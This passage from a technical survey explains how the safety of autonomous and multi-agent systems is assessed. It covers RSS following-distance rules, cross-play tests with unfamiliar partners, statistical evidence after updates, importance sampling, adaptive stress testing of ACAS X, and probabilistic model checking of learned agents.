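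A change affecting one task in 1,000 hardly matters for an office assistant that may fail once in 100 tasks. But for a car with a target of one fatality per billion hours, a rule that applies once in 1,000 hours leaves a bound a million times above the target. Retraining a neural network is worse, because it tends to change nearly every output slightly, which puts δ close to 1.

### Rules of responsibility

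Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes limits on other drivers' behaviour, rather than predicting what they will do, and requires the car to be safe whatever they do within those limits. RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

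For a car following another on a straight road, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and must then brake by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's.

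If one car follows another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the safe distance between them is 83 metres. This assumes that the rear car has a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than a = 3 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at b_min = 4 or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max = 8. If the rear car starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, it never hits the front car. With several cars nearby, the car calculates the restriction each one imposes and follows the strictest, so the calculation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of cars. If every driver followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no accidents.

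The guarantee fails if the front driver brakes harder than b_max. At 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car in the example could hit the stopped car at about 21 mph. A higher b_max makes this less likely but requires a longer gap. If the front car's braking had no assumed limit, the rear car would have to stay 139 metres back, as if the car ahead were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

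RSS also guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident. The car can still be hit, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it.

The calculation also requires accurate speeds. If the front car in the example is actually moving at 29 metres per second, the calculated gap is 3.7 metres too short. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) noted that the original distance formula assumes exact knowledge of every speed, and they wrote a version with delayed observations. They also found inconsistencies in the original definitions.

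For perception errors, the Mobileye paper relies on at least two independent sensing subsystems and claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough. The arithmetic supports this if the subsystems fail independently. Each could then fail about once in 32,000 hours and still meet a target of one joint failure in a billion hours. Showing that a subsystem fails no more often than that takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But if a shared cause such as heavy rain accounted for 1% of each subsystem's failures, they would fail together over 300 times as often as the target allows.

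The dependence on other drivers also remains. How often the driver ahead brakes harder than b_max may depend on what the tested car is doing, and an odd manoeuvre that confuses people could make them brake that hard. The RSS paper raises this objection to simulators, and it also applies to the limits in RSS. Still, RSS narrows an open-ended question about human behaviour to how often nearby drivers exceed a few stated limits when this planner is driving. Those events are far more common than fatal crashes, so a developer can count them after each update.

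### What simulation and staged deployment can add

Developers can check a simulator again for each new planner instead of assuming that its accuracy carries over. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports such a check. When its traffic model controlled every car, including the one under test, its score for physically feasible movement was 94.89. When an independent planner drove the test car, the score fell to 89.38 for a rule-based planner and 88.05 for a learned one. Losses of this size don't rule out using the simulator to find a planner's common mistakes, but a claim about one event in a billion would need far more accuracy. (The next section covers how to make such simulations efficient.)

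In a staged deployment, the developer releases the new planner to a few cars, watches what happens and then expands. This shows how real drivers react to the actual planner, which no recording or simulator can do, but it is slow. If a thousand cars drove day and night for 30 days without a fatal crash, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of fatal crashes is below about four per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one per million hours.

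Near misses are more frequent, but the same authors doubt that they predict the rarest and most difficult accidents. The early stages of deployment also differ from the final one. Ten driverless cars barely change a city's traffic, but a thousand may change how everyone drives and may all need the same help at once, as Waymo's taxis did in the San Francisco blackout. Each stage is a new joint policy, so a clean record at one stage supports moving to the next but does not prove that the next is safe.

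### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play testing measures how much an agent depends on the partners it trained with. Researchers train several teams separately, then pair an agent from one team with an agent from another. They compare the average cross-play score with the self-play score, which agents earn with their own training partners. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own team or can't handle the situations that an unfamiliar partner creates.

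*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates private conventions with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and earn the point every time. Two agents from different teams have probably settled on different levers, and only about one such pair in nine would match. The sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

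The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. One type of agent averaged 23.97 with its training partners and 2.52 with agents of the same type from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The researchers' training method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each agent so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. Together with an extra training task, it raised the average with agents from other training runs to 22.07 and left the average with training partners unchanged.

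The agents did worse with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 9 of the 20 games, compared with 9.15 points and 17 games with the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of itself, so a good cross-play score among similar agents is weak evidence of how well an agent will do with people.

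Agents that cooperate well with strangers can also do worse with familiar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners and 17.36 with strangers, while agents trained with the paper's new method scored 20.52 and 20.41 respectively. Other-Play would therefore be the better choice unless the team's members change.

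In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied why agents fail with partners they didn't train with in a cooking game based on Overcooked. They trained ten pairs of agents for each kitchen layout. In two easy layouts, the average score barely changed with new partners (259 to 257 in one, no change in the other), but in three others it fell from 214 to 96, from 199 to 138, and from 163 to 59. Results also varied widely between the new pairs, with some doing well and others failing completely.

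The researchers suspected that many agents were failing because an unfamiliar partner's slightly different movements led to positions they had never seen. They collected positions from games between agents that had not trained together and started training games from them, though each agent still trained only with its own partner. Scores with unfamiliar partners rose to 198, 193 and 140. The researchers attribute most of the gap to unfamiliar positions. That explanation fits the second layout, where the gap shrank by 87%, better than the first, where it shrank by 40%. The experiment gives assessors a reason to record which situations an agent's tests covered, because a new partner may take it outside them.

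Most researchers create unfamiliar partners for an agent by running the same code with different random seeds, which may be too easy a test. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) compared this with pairing agents from 11 different implementations of Other-Play. The average score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations, a difference well within the margin of error. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one method. The researchers had also discarded 11 other implementations whose agents did poorly even with their own partners, whereas a company can't discard its competitors' agents.

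Language models also do better with some partners than others, even though they don't train as pairs. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze to solve. Each agent saw about half the map, and they had to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone with both halves of the map. In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row.

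Mixed pairs sometimes did worse than two copies of their weaker member. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, for example, each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. The order of speaking also mattered. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal by a valid route, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may coordinate better, but a test of a pair still has to specify which model starts.

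### Which evidence survives an update

During a gradual release, old and new versions of an agent are in use together. If five agents each have three live versions, they can form 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Showing that every configuration fails less than once in 1,000 demands would take 2,995 failure-free demands per configuration, or 727,785 in total. Releasing a fourth version of one agent would add 81 configurations.

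Testers can run fewer tests by drawing configurations at random in proportion to their use. Then 2,995 demands without a failure are enough for a claim about the average failure rate. But if all the configurations are equally common, one of them could fail on 24% of its demands while the average stayed at one in 1,000. Testers can also choose just 11 of the 243 configurations so that every pair of versions runs together at least once. This would catch two versions that never work together, but not a failure that requires three particular versions or happens only occasionally. The most effective remedy is to release the five agents as a set, which leaves three configurations. One company can do this with its own software, but competing car manufacturers cannot.

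When developers retrain one agent, they have to retest the whole team, but some evidence about the other agents remains valid. For example, if they retrain the programmer but not the reviewer, an earlier measurement of how often the reviewer misses a certain kind of bug still holds for that kind of bug in the same context. They have to measure again how often the reviewer encounters such bugs, because the retrained programmer may make different mistakes.

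Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors keep some of their earlier confidence in a system after it changes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes work that supports claims about a new system when there is evidence that it improves on the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds the case of a system moving to a new environment. Retraining one agent in a team involves both cases, because the retrained agent replaces an old one and its teammates get a new environment.

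If an assessor is 90% confident that the old team failed at most once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new team is no worse, the assessor can be at least 80% confident that the new team meets the same limit. By the formula given earlier, the assessor then needs 1,731 demands without a failure to become 95% confident that the new team fails at most once in 1,000, compared with 2,995 in the classical test. This reduction depends on the belief that the new team is no worse, and a better score for the retrained agent alone doesn't justify that belief, as the merging example shows.

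An agent can also influence a team after it is removed, through the files and notes it leaves behind. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested language-model agents on work that spanned several sessions, replacing the model partway through. The new model performed differently when it inherited its predecessor's history than when it had worked from the start, and it generally did better if the predecessor was stronger. These differences remained among runs whose earlier sessions had the same successes and failures. The paper describes the results as consistent with the new model adopting old habits, but not as proof of it. To be safe, testers should start some tests of a new version from histories that the old version produced.

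### Agents that keep learning

If agents learn while in operation, each agent's update changes the conditions for all the others. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a team of language models that share one conversation and are retrained one at a time. To save money, developers often collect example conversations once and use them for every agent, so by the fifth agent the examples are four updates out of date.

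The researchers derived an upper limit on the damage this can do. If each update can shift the conversations by one unit, the penalty for n agents is at most n(n + 1)/2 units with old examples, and at most n units if the developers collect new ones after every update. For a team of five, the limits are 15 and 5 units; for a team of ten, they are 55 and 10. These limits apply to the team's average reward, not its failure probability.

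Small updates don't guarantee small changes in behaviour either. The paper bounds the shift in the share of time the team spends in any given kind of situation at √2 × γ/(1 − γ) × √K, where K measures how much the agent's messages have changed and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and K at only 0.01, the bound is 1.27. A share of time can't change by more than 1, so this bound doesn't exclude any possible shift. The guarantee also doesn't cover replacing an agent with a different model, though it does cover the updates that follow.

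Continued learning also makes a test record weaker evidence about future demands. If a team learns after every demand, a slightly different joint policy handles each of 2,995 failure-free demands, and yet another will handle the next one. The betting test described earlier remains valid, but it shows only that the team's reliability exceeded the required level at some point during the test, and the team may have become worse since. A claim about future demands therefore needs a limit on further change. The simplest limit is to stop the agents learning in operation, retrain them separately and release the result as a new version. Developers then have to test each release with the agents it will work with.

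## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Testing every release in real use would be slow and dangerous, so developers run most tests in simulators, which model the other agents and the surroundings. A simulator can run encounters far faster than they occur in real traffic, but a good system fails so rarely that simulation may still be too slow to estimate its failure rate.

### The cost of plain simulation

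The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws n demands at random from the operational profile, simulates each one and takes the share that fail as the estimate. If the true failure probability is p, the typical error relative to p is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure probability of one in a million, that means 100 million runs. By the 3/n rule given earlier, three million runs without a failure would be enough to show that p is below one in a million, but not to measure it.

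Adding agents doesn't change the formula, although each run takes longer to compute. Shortcuts become harder to find, because they depend on knowing where the failures are, and the number of places to look grows exponentially with the number of agents. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulated a car turning left onto a busy road. They described each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal, rounded to give 900 possible states. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, and five have about 590 trillion. If four other drivers can each take one of seven actions at every step, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 joint options per step and about 10^64 possible sequences in 19 steps, which is less than four seconds of driving.

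### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces more failures by simulating dangerous demands more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight. Let D(x) be the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The weight is

w(x) = D(x) / q(x),

and the estimate of the failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. A demand that is 500 times too common in the simulation counts for 1/500 as much, so the estimate is right on average, as long as q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

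Suppose the driver behind a merging car is distracted in one merge in 1,000, and the merging car crashes in 1% of those merges and never in the others. The crash probability is then 1 in 100,000, and plain simulation needs about 10 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. A tester can instead make the driver distracted in half of the runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a distracted driver, and about 100 of these end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000, and its relative error is still about 10%, with one five-hundredth as many runs.

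The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester is mistaken about which conditions lead to failures. Suppose the car also crashes once in every 100,000 merges with an attentive driver behind, which doubles the true crash rate. The 10,000 runs with an attentive driver have only a 10% chance of including such a crash. Nine times out of ten, the tester will report about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. If such a crash appears, its weight is almost 2, a thousand times the weight of the other crashes, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in 100,000.

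The ideal q would generate only failures, each in proportion to how often it really occurs. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires already knowing that probability, but the cross-entropy method approximates the distribution in rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as how hard the other drivers tend to brake, and simulates perhaps 1,000 demands. The tester then takes the 100 runs that came closest to a failure, weights them as above, and adjusts the settings to fit those runs as well as possible, using cross-entropy to measure the misfit. The next round draws from the adjusted distribution, and the rounds continue until enough runs fail.

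The result of the cross-entropy method depends on the family of distributions it uses. If crashes happen when the other driver either brakes too late or speeds up, a distribution with a single peak may concentrate on one cause and rarely produce the other. In the five-vehicle scene that Corso and colleagues simulated, the method raised the share of runs that crashed from 0.11% to only 0.27%.

### A guarantee for a limited number of runs

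Testers also need an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, and the usual binomial formula doesn't apply when failures have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that does. They draw a share α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary profile. Every demand then keeps at least 1 − α of its ordinary probability, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

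Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

One test of the bound used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.38%, with 99.9999% confidence. The binomial bound from plain simulation was 1.43%, and 100 million plain runs gave an estimate of about 1.37% for the true failure rate.

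These failures are common by safety standards, and the bound is less useful for rare ones. At 95% confidence its last term is at least 8.6/n, so certifying a failure probability below one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs, however well the tester chose the dangerous region. Plain simulation needs only three million runs if none of them fails. The bound needs the extra runs so that its guarantee holds even when some failures lie outside the chosen region, as the crashes with attentive drivers did. To certify a very low failure rate with far fewer runs, a tester needs separate evidence that the search has found every important kind of failure.

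### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for failures automatically. A learning agent acts as an adversary that controls the random events in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or other pilots' manoeuvres. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. A run that ends in a failure earns a bonus, and any other run receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary learns to look for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

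Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. When a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away, the system gives the pilot an instruction, such as to climb or descend at a certain rate. The older system, TCAS, uses rules written by engineers, while ACAS X looks up a score for each possible instruction in a large table (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Its developers computed the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from a collision to find the best instruction at every earlier moment. Because nobody chose its individual decisions by hand, assessors have to study ACAS X's behaviour much as they would a neural network's, even though it did not learn from experience.

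The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a probability distribution over how aircraft move when they are near each other. Researchers used nine months of US radar tracks to build models for testing ACAS X. One Bayesian network generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates the changes at each time step. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be actual collisions.

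Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. Plain simulation found none in the same computing time. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. An instruction to climb, which had been correct when the system issued it, then sent the lower aircraft up towards the other one.

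Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters found near mid-air collisions in 25, including some that could not happen with two aircraft. Aircraft with ACAS X coordinate in pairs by sending messages that amount to "do not climb" or "do not descend". With three aircraft, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failures found, all three received contradictory messages. The system gave them all the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

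The 18% figure is the share of starting positions from which the adversary, in 2,000 attempts, found at least one way to cause a near mid-air collision, not the probability of failure. In ordinary simulations of a later prototype, using encounters from the same model, the near mid-air collision rate was 0.017%. The paper reports a probability density for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a density isn't a probability, and adding up the densities of a few failures doesn't give a failure rate. If a search finds no failures, there may still be some.

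Developers can still use the failures to decide what to fix, and the same search can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulations and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found failures specific to ACAS X from 10 of them and failures specific to TCAS from 22. A developer who has retrained an agent could use this search to find failures that the old version avoided.

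An adversary can also waste effort on crashes that no driver could prevent, such as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment. Rewarding likely events discourages this. *Dynasto* (2026) describes another safeguard for driving tests, a reward that favours collisions in which the adversary drove plausibly.

### Splitting a scene into pairs

Corso and colleagues made their five-vehicle scene easier to search by dividing it into four problems, each with the tested car and one other vehicle. For each pair, they used dynamic programming to calculate the probability vᵢ(s) of a crash from any state s. A neural network then combined the four results:

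v(s) = w₀(s)v₀(s) + w₁(s)v₁(s) + … + w₄(s)v₄(s).

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the situation. The extra term v₀ is an estimate that the network learns from simulations of the whole scene, to make up for what the pairs leave out. The simulator then chooses the other drivers' actions more often when those actions lead to states where v is high.

With this method, 22.2% of the runs ended in a crash, compared with 3.3% when the simulator chose every action equally often. The crashes were also far more likely to occur in reality than those found by choosing actions equally often. In one, a driver signals a turn but continues straight, and the tested car pulls out too early. As with ACAS X, the 22.2% measures how well the search works. The estimated failure probability in this scene is the 0.11% from plain simulation, and the researchers left a more precise estimate to later work.

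The method allows only one driver to depart from normal driving at each step, which reduces the options from 2,401 to 28 and keeps the calculation manageable. It therefore can't find a crash that requires two drivers to brake unexpectedly at the same moment. If the four drivers acted independently, with the probabilities in the paper, about 6% of 19-step runs would include at least one step in which two or more of them departed from normal driving.

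Pairwise simulations also leave out chains of reactions. One car may cut in, making a second car brake and close the gap that the tested car was heading for. In a simulation of the tested car and the second car alone, the second car has no reason to brake. The network can learn about such chains from the whole scene, but the pairwise results steer the simulation towards other kinds of crash, so the chains may seldom appear. The conflict among three aircraft would never appear in pairs, because an aircraft with only one neighbour can't receive contradictory messages. Testers who use pairs to speed up the search should therefore also run plain simulations of the whole scene.

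ACAS X uses a similar shortcut when it meets several aircraft at once. According to Katz and colleagues, it evaluates each possible instruction against each aircraft separately, then chooses the instruction whose worst result is least bad.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In a long drive among many vehicles, most moments have no bearing on safety. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that tests become much more efficient even if the surrounding cars drive dangerously only occasionally. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when one of those cars should drive dangerously. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because the few informative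 moments were lost among the rest, so the researchers deleted the uninformative moments from the training data and joined up what was left. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

They then tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate with the required precision, while the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, not counting training. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, and the importance weights corrected for this. The number of tests fell by a smaller factor because the weights were uneven. Plain simulation would produce about 30 crashes over its full set of tests and the trained traffic about 290, so each crash in the trained traffic provided only a tenth as much information.

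The same paper describes a case where importance sampling missed failures. When the team collected training data with the policy that the network was currently learning, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed policy.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built this approach into a test that an independent organisation could run. A car first has to handle 14 standard scenarios, then drives in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed six of the scenarios according to the abstract and eight according to the main text. In simulated traffic, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could have measured a crash rate this high, since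 33,000 miles would produce about 100 crashes, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on a car as safe as a human driver. The test did reveal a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers fixed it.

It is unclear how far these savings extend to more complex traffic. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, importance weights can vary so much in complex scenes that the method becomes very inefficient, and many approaches handle only short stretches of road with few moving objects. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead select test cases from recorded driving, aiming for a set that both represents ordinary traffic and covers high-risk situations.

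### Errors in the simulator

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its estimates have the same expected value as those from simulated natural traffic. The crash rate on real roads may differ. They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, which removes errors in the model of the car but not in the model of the other drivers.

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. In the merging example, if drivers are really distracted in three merges out of 1,000 instead of one, the true crash rate is 3 in 100,000, but the estimate will stay close to 1 in 100,000. Errors in the simulator's probabilities multiply when a failure takes several steps. If a crash requires three unusual actions, and each is twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, the true crash rate is eight times the estimate.

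Treating the other agents as independent can cause a much larger error. If two drivers each brake hard in one encounter in 1,000, assuming independence implies that both brake hard in one encounter in a million. If half of all hard braking is a response to something both drivers can see, such as an obstacle, both brake hard in about one encounter in 2,000.

With importance sampling, the tester can check how much these assumptions matter by replacing D(x) with another plausible profile and recalculating the weights, without running any new simulations. If the share of merges with a distracted driver could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 in 1,000, the estimate ranges from 0.5 to 3 crashes per 100,000, and the tester should report that range along with the sampling error. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that the simulator never produces.

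Errors can also push the estimate in opposite directions. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the sensors had no noise and pilots always followed the system's instructions after a fixed delay. Real pilots sometimes don't. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller whose instructions conflicted with those of TCAS. These simplifications make the system look safer than it is. But the simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful, which makes the system look more dangerous. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

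The developers of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters in two sets of flight tests and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. These tests keep the aircraft well apart for safety. They can show whether simulated aircraft respond as real ones do, but not how often pilots create a rare and dangerous combination of movements. For cars, a simulator validated with one planner may also be wrong about how people react to the next, as the previous section described.

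Results from studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of encounters.

| Simulated encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters, TCAS | Same, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |

The same version of ACAS X has failure rates that differ more than a hundredfold between the three encounter sets. Estimating its absolute failure probability therefore requires knowing which encounters aircraft really have. The claim that it is safer than TCAS has better support, because it holds in all three sets and because many errors in an encounter model affect both systems alike. The size of the improvement is less certain, because it varies between the sets and because the two systems give pilots different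 instructions, so an error in the model of how pilots respond may favour one of them.

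## Proving bounds with formal verification

Simulation can miss a failure even after millions of encounters. Model checking instead uses a mathematical model of the system to compute whether a stated property holds in every possible run, or the probability that it holds. The result has no sampling error, but it applies only to the model, and the real agents may behave differently.

### From fixed policies to a failure probability

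The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state and a set of actions, and it gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything an agent remembers has to be part of the state. An MDP doesn't specify which actions the agents will choose. Once an assessor fixes every agent's policy, no choices are left open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain and a computer can calculate its failure probability.

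Suppose two delivery robots arrive on opposite sides of a doorway. At each step, each robot either goes or waits. If both go, they collide. If only one goes, both get through safely, and if both wait, they face the same choice again. Let each robot go with probability one half. At each step they then collide with probability 1/4 and try again with probability 1/4, so the probability x of an eventual collision satisfies

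x = 1/4 + x/4,

which gives x = 1/3. A larger system has one such equation for every state s:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of x is 1 in failure states and 0 in states from which no failure is possible.

The calculation needs a list of the system's possible states. Such a list can be made for robots on a grid, but the state of a language-model team includes its entire conversation, and nobody can list all possible conversations.

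### When the other agents' policies are unknown

The one-in-three risk applies only when both robots follow the same rule. If the first robot still goes half the time but its partner goes with probability b, they collide with probability b/(1 + b). The worst case for the first robot is a partner that always goes, which raises the collision probability to one half.

A stochastic game leaves the choices of several agents open. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes two main kinds, one of which is the turn-based game, where each state is controlled by a single agent. To find the highest probability of success that a group of agents can guarantee, the model checker treats all other agents as opponents trying to prevent success. It gives the goal states a value of 1 and all others 0, then updates every state repeatedly. The new value is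 that of the best action for the group if the group controls the state, and that of the worst if an opponent does. The values converge to the guaranteed probability.

In a concurrent game, the agents choose at the same time, and the best strategy may involve chance. A robot at the doorway that follows a timetable, such as waiting twice and then going, will collide with an opponent that knows the timetable. A robot that goes with probability 1% at each step has at most a 1% chance of a collision, whatever the other robot does. But if the other robot always waits, getting through takes 100 steps on average.

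Most agents are not trying to cause accidents, so the worst case can be far too pessimistic. Parker also describes calculations based on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. The doorway has two obvious equilibria, since either robot can go first while the other waits. If each robot follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide. A probability calculated for an equilibrium therefore bounds the risk only if all the agents follow that equilibrium. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, can coordinate them, and Parker reports that equilibria with such a signal are also easier to compute.

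A developer who controls every agent can fix all the policies and compute one failure probability. When other people control some of the agents, a worst-case bound is safer, but it requires assumptions about which actions those agents can take. Mobileye, for example, assumes limits on how hard other drivers brake.

### Checking trained agents

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) calculated these probabilities for teams of neural networks that take turns. The user describes the environment in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, and includes a variable that records which agent's turn it is. A joint-policy wrapper reads this variable, passes the current state to that agent's network and returns the action the network chooses. The model checker can then treat the team as a single agent with one policy.

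Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the wrapper for an action and adds every state the action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more to add. The resulting Markov chain leaves out everything these particular agents would never do.

In one test, three agents collected coins on a four-by-four grid. They could attack each other, and the game ended if two of them collided. The Markov chain had 199 states, and the tool took 47 seconds to compute a collision probability of 0.36. Gross trained these agents only to test the method, so the figure doesn't show how well learned agents can avoid each other.

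Simulation could have estimated this collision rate to within 10% in about 180 runs. The exact calculation is more useful for rare events. It gave a probability of 0.001 that the second agent gets knocked out, which would take about 100,000 runs to estimate as precisely. It also showed that the other two agents never get knocked out, which simulation could not prove.

The largest test was a battle from the video game *Pokémon*, in which two agents each start with 100 hit points and limited supplies of special attacks and healing items. Each agent can have 101 hit-point values and 216 combinations of supplies, so the two agents have about 476 million joint states, even before counting whether either is asleep or poisoned. This growth in the number of states is called state explosion. A standard model checker, which builds the model for every possible policy, ran out of memory. Gross's method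 did not finish within the 24-hour time limit.

Holding the policies fixed helped in a shorter version of the game, with 20 hit points and one healing item left. The standard model had 31.5 million states and still did not fit in memory, while the trained agents could reach only 6,720 states. In a simpler gambling game, the standard method could handle 23 agents and Gross's method could handle more than 100. But the model for 100 agents had 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state had only one successor and nothing was random. This test doesn't show that the method can handle 100 agents that affect each other in complicated ways.

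The method also changes any policy that chooses at random so that it always takes the most likely action. If the doorway robots each went with probability 40%, they would collide 25% of the time. With this change, both would always wait, and the calculated collision probability would be zero. The result is therefore valid only if the developer makes the same change to the deployed agents.

### Verifying the plan before training

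A developer can avoid some of the state explosion by checking a simpler model before the agents start learning. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) calls this approach assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. In one of its test problems, robots patrol a building while avoiding radiation.

The developer first lists the goals, the risks and the safety requirements, then builds an abstract MDP that keeps only the details relevant to them. For example, a building with hundreds of grid positions may become a handful of rooms, with a risk assigned to each move between them. A model checker then searches for abstract policies that meet the requirements, such as visiting every patrol point while keeping the risk of damage below a limit. Finally, the developer picks one of these policies and removes from the learning problem every action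 that conflicts with it. The robots learn the remaining details by trial and error.

The safety guarantee covers training as well as use, and it doesn't depend on which policy the agents learn within the constraints. Developers can therefore retrain the agents without redoing the proof, as long as the constraints and the environment stay the same. Most of the test evidence described earlier no longer applies after retraining.

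Riley states that the guarantee requires accurate knowledge of the relevant parts of the environment, and that the agents will reach their goals only if they have enough time to learn. The abstraction also limits what the proof covers. A model that records only which room each robot is in can be used to keep robots out of a dangerous room, but not to rule out a collision between two robots in the same room.

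### ACAS Xu: properties of a network

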